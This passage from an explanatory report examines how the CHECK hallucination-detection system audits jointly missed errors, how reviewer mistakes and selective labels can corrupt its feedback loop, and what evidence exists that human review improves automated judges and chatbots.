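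Reviewing claims that both detectors flag can reveal overlapping errors earlier. In a sample of 100 such claims, about six would be true if the detectors' errors were independent, and about 23 if they overlapped. However, this measures shared false alarms, and detectors can share many of those without sharing many misses.

Reviewer errors are a bigger threat to this audit than to ordinary review. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, a sample of 300 will produce about 15 false joint misses alongside the single real one. The hospital would then estimate more than 400 joint misses instead of 30. Even if a second, independent reviewer with the same error rate rechecked the rejected claims, about one mistaken rejection would remain on average, as many as the real misses. Every claim that an audit marks as false therefore needs an especially careful check against the original sources,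 preferably by several people.

### Putting the verdicts back into the system

CHECK is supposed to improve with use. According to Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues, validated results of expert review go back into the database and the classifier. If a reviewer finds that the 2021 sotorasib label is outdated, someone adds the 2025 approval to the database. If the reviewer finds that the classifier wrongly accepted "KRAS G12D", that claim becomes a training example labelled as a hallucination.

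Retraining on the reviewed claims alone could make the classifier worse. In the invented population with independent errors, the claims that the classifier flags are more often false than those it accepts, but among the disputed claims the order reverses:

| Classifier's verdict | False, all claims | False, disputed claims only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flag | 47% | 12% |
| Accept | 2.4% | 30% |

If the classifier accepts a disputed claim, the checker must have flagged it, so the claim is more likely to be false. A classifier trained only on disputes could therefore learn that signs of uncertainty make a claim more likely to be true. Statisticians call this a problem of selective labels, because the system's own decisions determine which claims get a label. The audited claims can correct this bias if each one is weighted in training by the number of claims it represents. In the example, each of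 the 300 audited claims that both detectors accepted would have a weight of about 26.

Adding the other agreed claims to the training set, with the label that both detectors gave them, would teach the classifier the mistakes it already shares with the checker, even though it looks like less work. With overlapping errors, it would add 90 false claims labelled as facts and 225 true ones labelled as hallucinations. Since CHECK's classifier started with the checker's labels, each round of this training would probably make the two more alike. The review queue would then shrink while joint misses increased.

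Reviewer errors do the most lasting damage when they enter the reference. Of the 575 claims that only the checker flags, 170 are false. A reviewer who misjudges 5% of these false claims will approve eight or nine, and may then "correct" the reference to support them. The checker will then accept those claims, as the classifier already does, so the system will miss errors it used to catch whenever a model repeats them.

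A reviewer's verdict alone should never change the reference. A second person should confirm the change from an original document, and the reference should store that document with its date, along with the old entry in case someone has to reverse the change. The developers also need to keep some audited claims out of training, or they will have no independent way to test the next version.

### Does the loop improve anything?

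Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues don't report comparing CHECK before and after a round of feedback. They publish results from only one human review of its verdicts, a review of 20 coverage gaps, and don't report using it to change the system. They also describe asking people to label a sample of answers as fact or hallucination to test the classifier, but give no accuracy figure.

Stoianov and colleagues describe a correction loop that is in use. A GPT-5.2 agent called Walker compares old replies by support staff with the company's reference and customer data, and groups the claims it can't support. A content editor examines each group that concerns the reference. If the information is already in the reference, the editor records that Walker missed it. If it is in another company document, the editor adds that document, and if nobody has written it down, the editor asks the responsible team.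 One rule added this way is that a promotion's status updates within 96 hours.

In a test on 100 examples, Walker found 90% of the gaps, but about a third of its flags were false alarms (66% precision), so people need to review them. Analysing the report took about a day, and revising the text took an estimated five days.

The share of checked items with full support rose from 60% in the pilot to 76% after the revisions, though it dipped from 65% to 63% in an intermediate draft with a longer reference. The gain probably reflects some real improvement in the reference, but how much is unclear because each figure comes from a different set of replies, the checking instructions changed along the way, and customer data may have been missing from the first run. Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge that better coverage doesn't by itself show that the chatbot improved.

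The researchers provide stronger evidence that human verdicts can improve an automatic judge. This judge, a different one from that in the audit, decided whether an answer addressed the customer's request. A language model read samples of the judge's mistakes with the human votes and comments, and proposed changes to the judge's instructions. The researchers kept a change only if it improved the results on 276 development answers, then made further edits by hand. On 270 new answers from other versions of the chatbot, the judge caught 75% of the errors that humans had identified, up from 42%, and its precision rose slightly, from 61% to 65%.

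Feedback also seems to have improved the chatbot itself. Experts reviewed 674 of its answers, and the researchers turned the recurring errors into automatic checks that lowered the model's reward during training. Replacing an earlier, more general penalty with these checks, while leaving the main part of the reward unchanged, reduced the share of answers flagged for hallucinations from 12.3% to 8.1%. A GPT-5.5 judge flagged the answers, so neither figure includes errors it missed. In a live trial, experts found errors in 9% of the finished system's conversations and 26% of the old rule-based bot's, but the two systems differed in almost every part, so the trial doesn't show how much the feedback helped.

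These results make it plausible that CHECK's loop could work, but none comes from a loop fed by disagreements between a checker and a classifier. To test CHECK's loop, a developer could keep a frozen copy of the system, run the old and new versions on the same fresh claims, and have reviewers judge a random sample without knowing either version's verdicts. The sample would have to be large, because if feedback cut the joint misses in the overlapping population from 90 to 45, an audit of 300 accepted claims would find about two misses instead of three.
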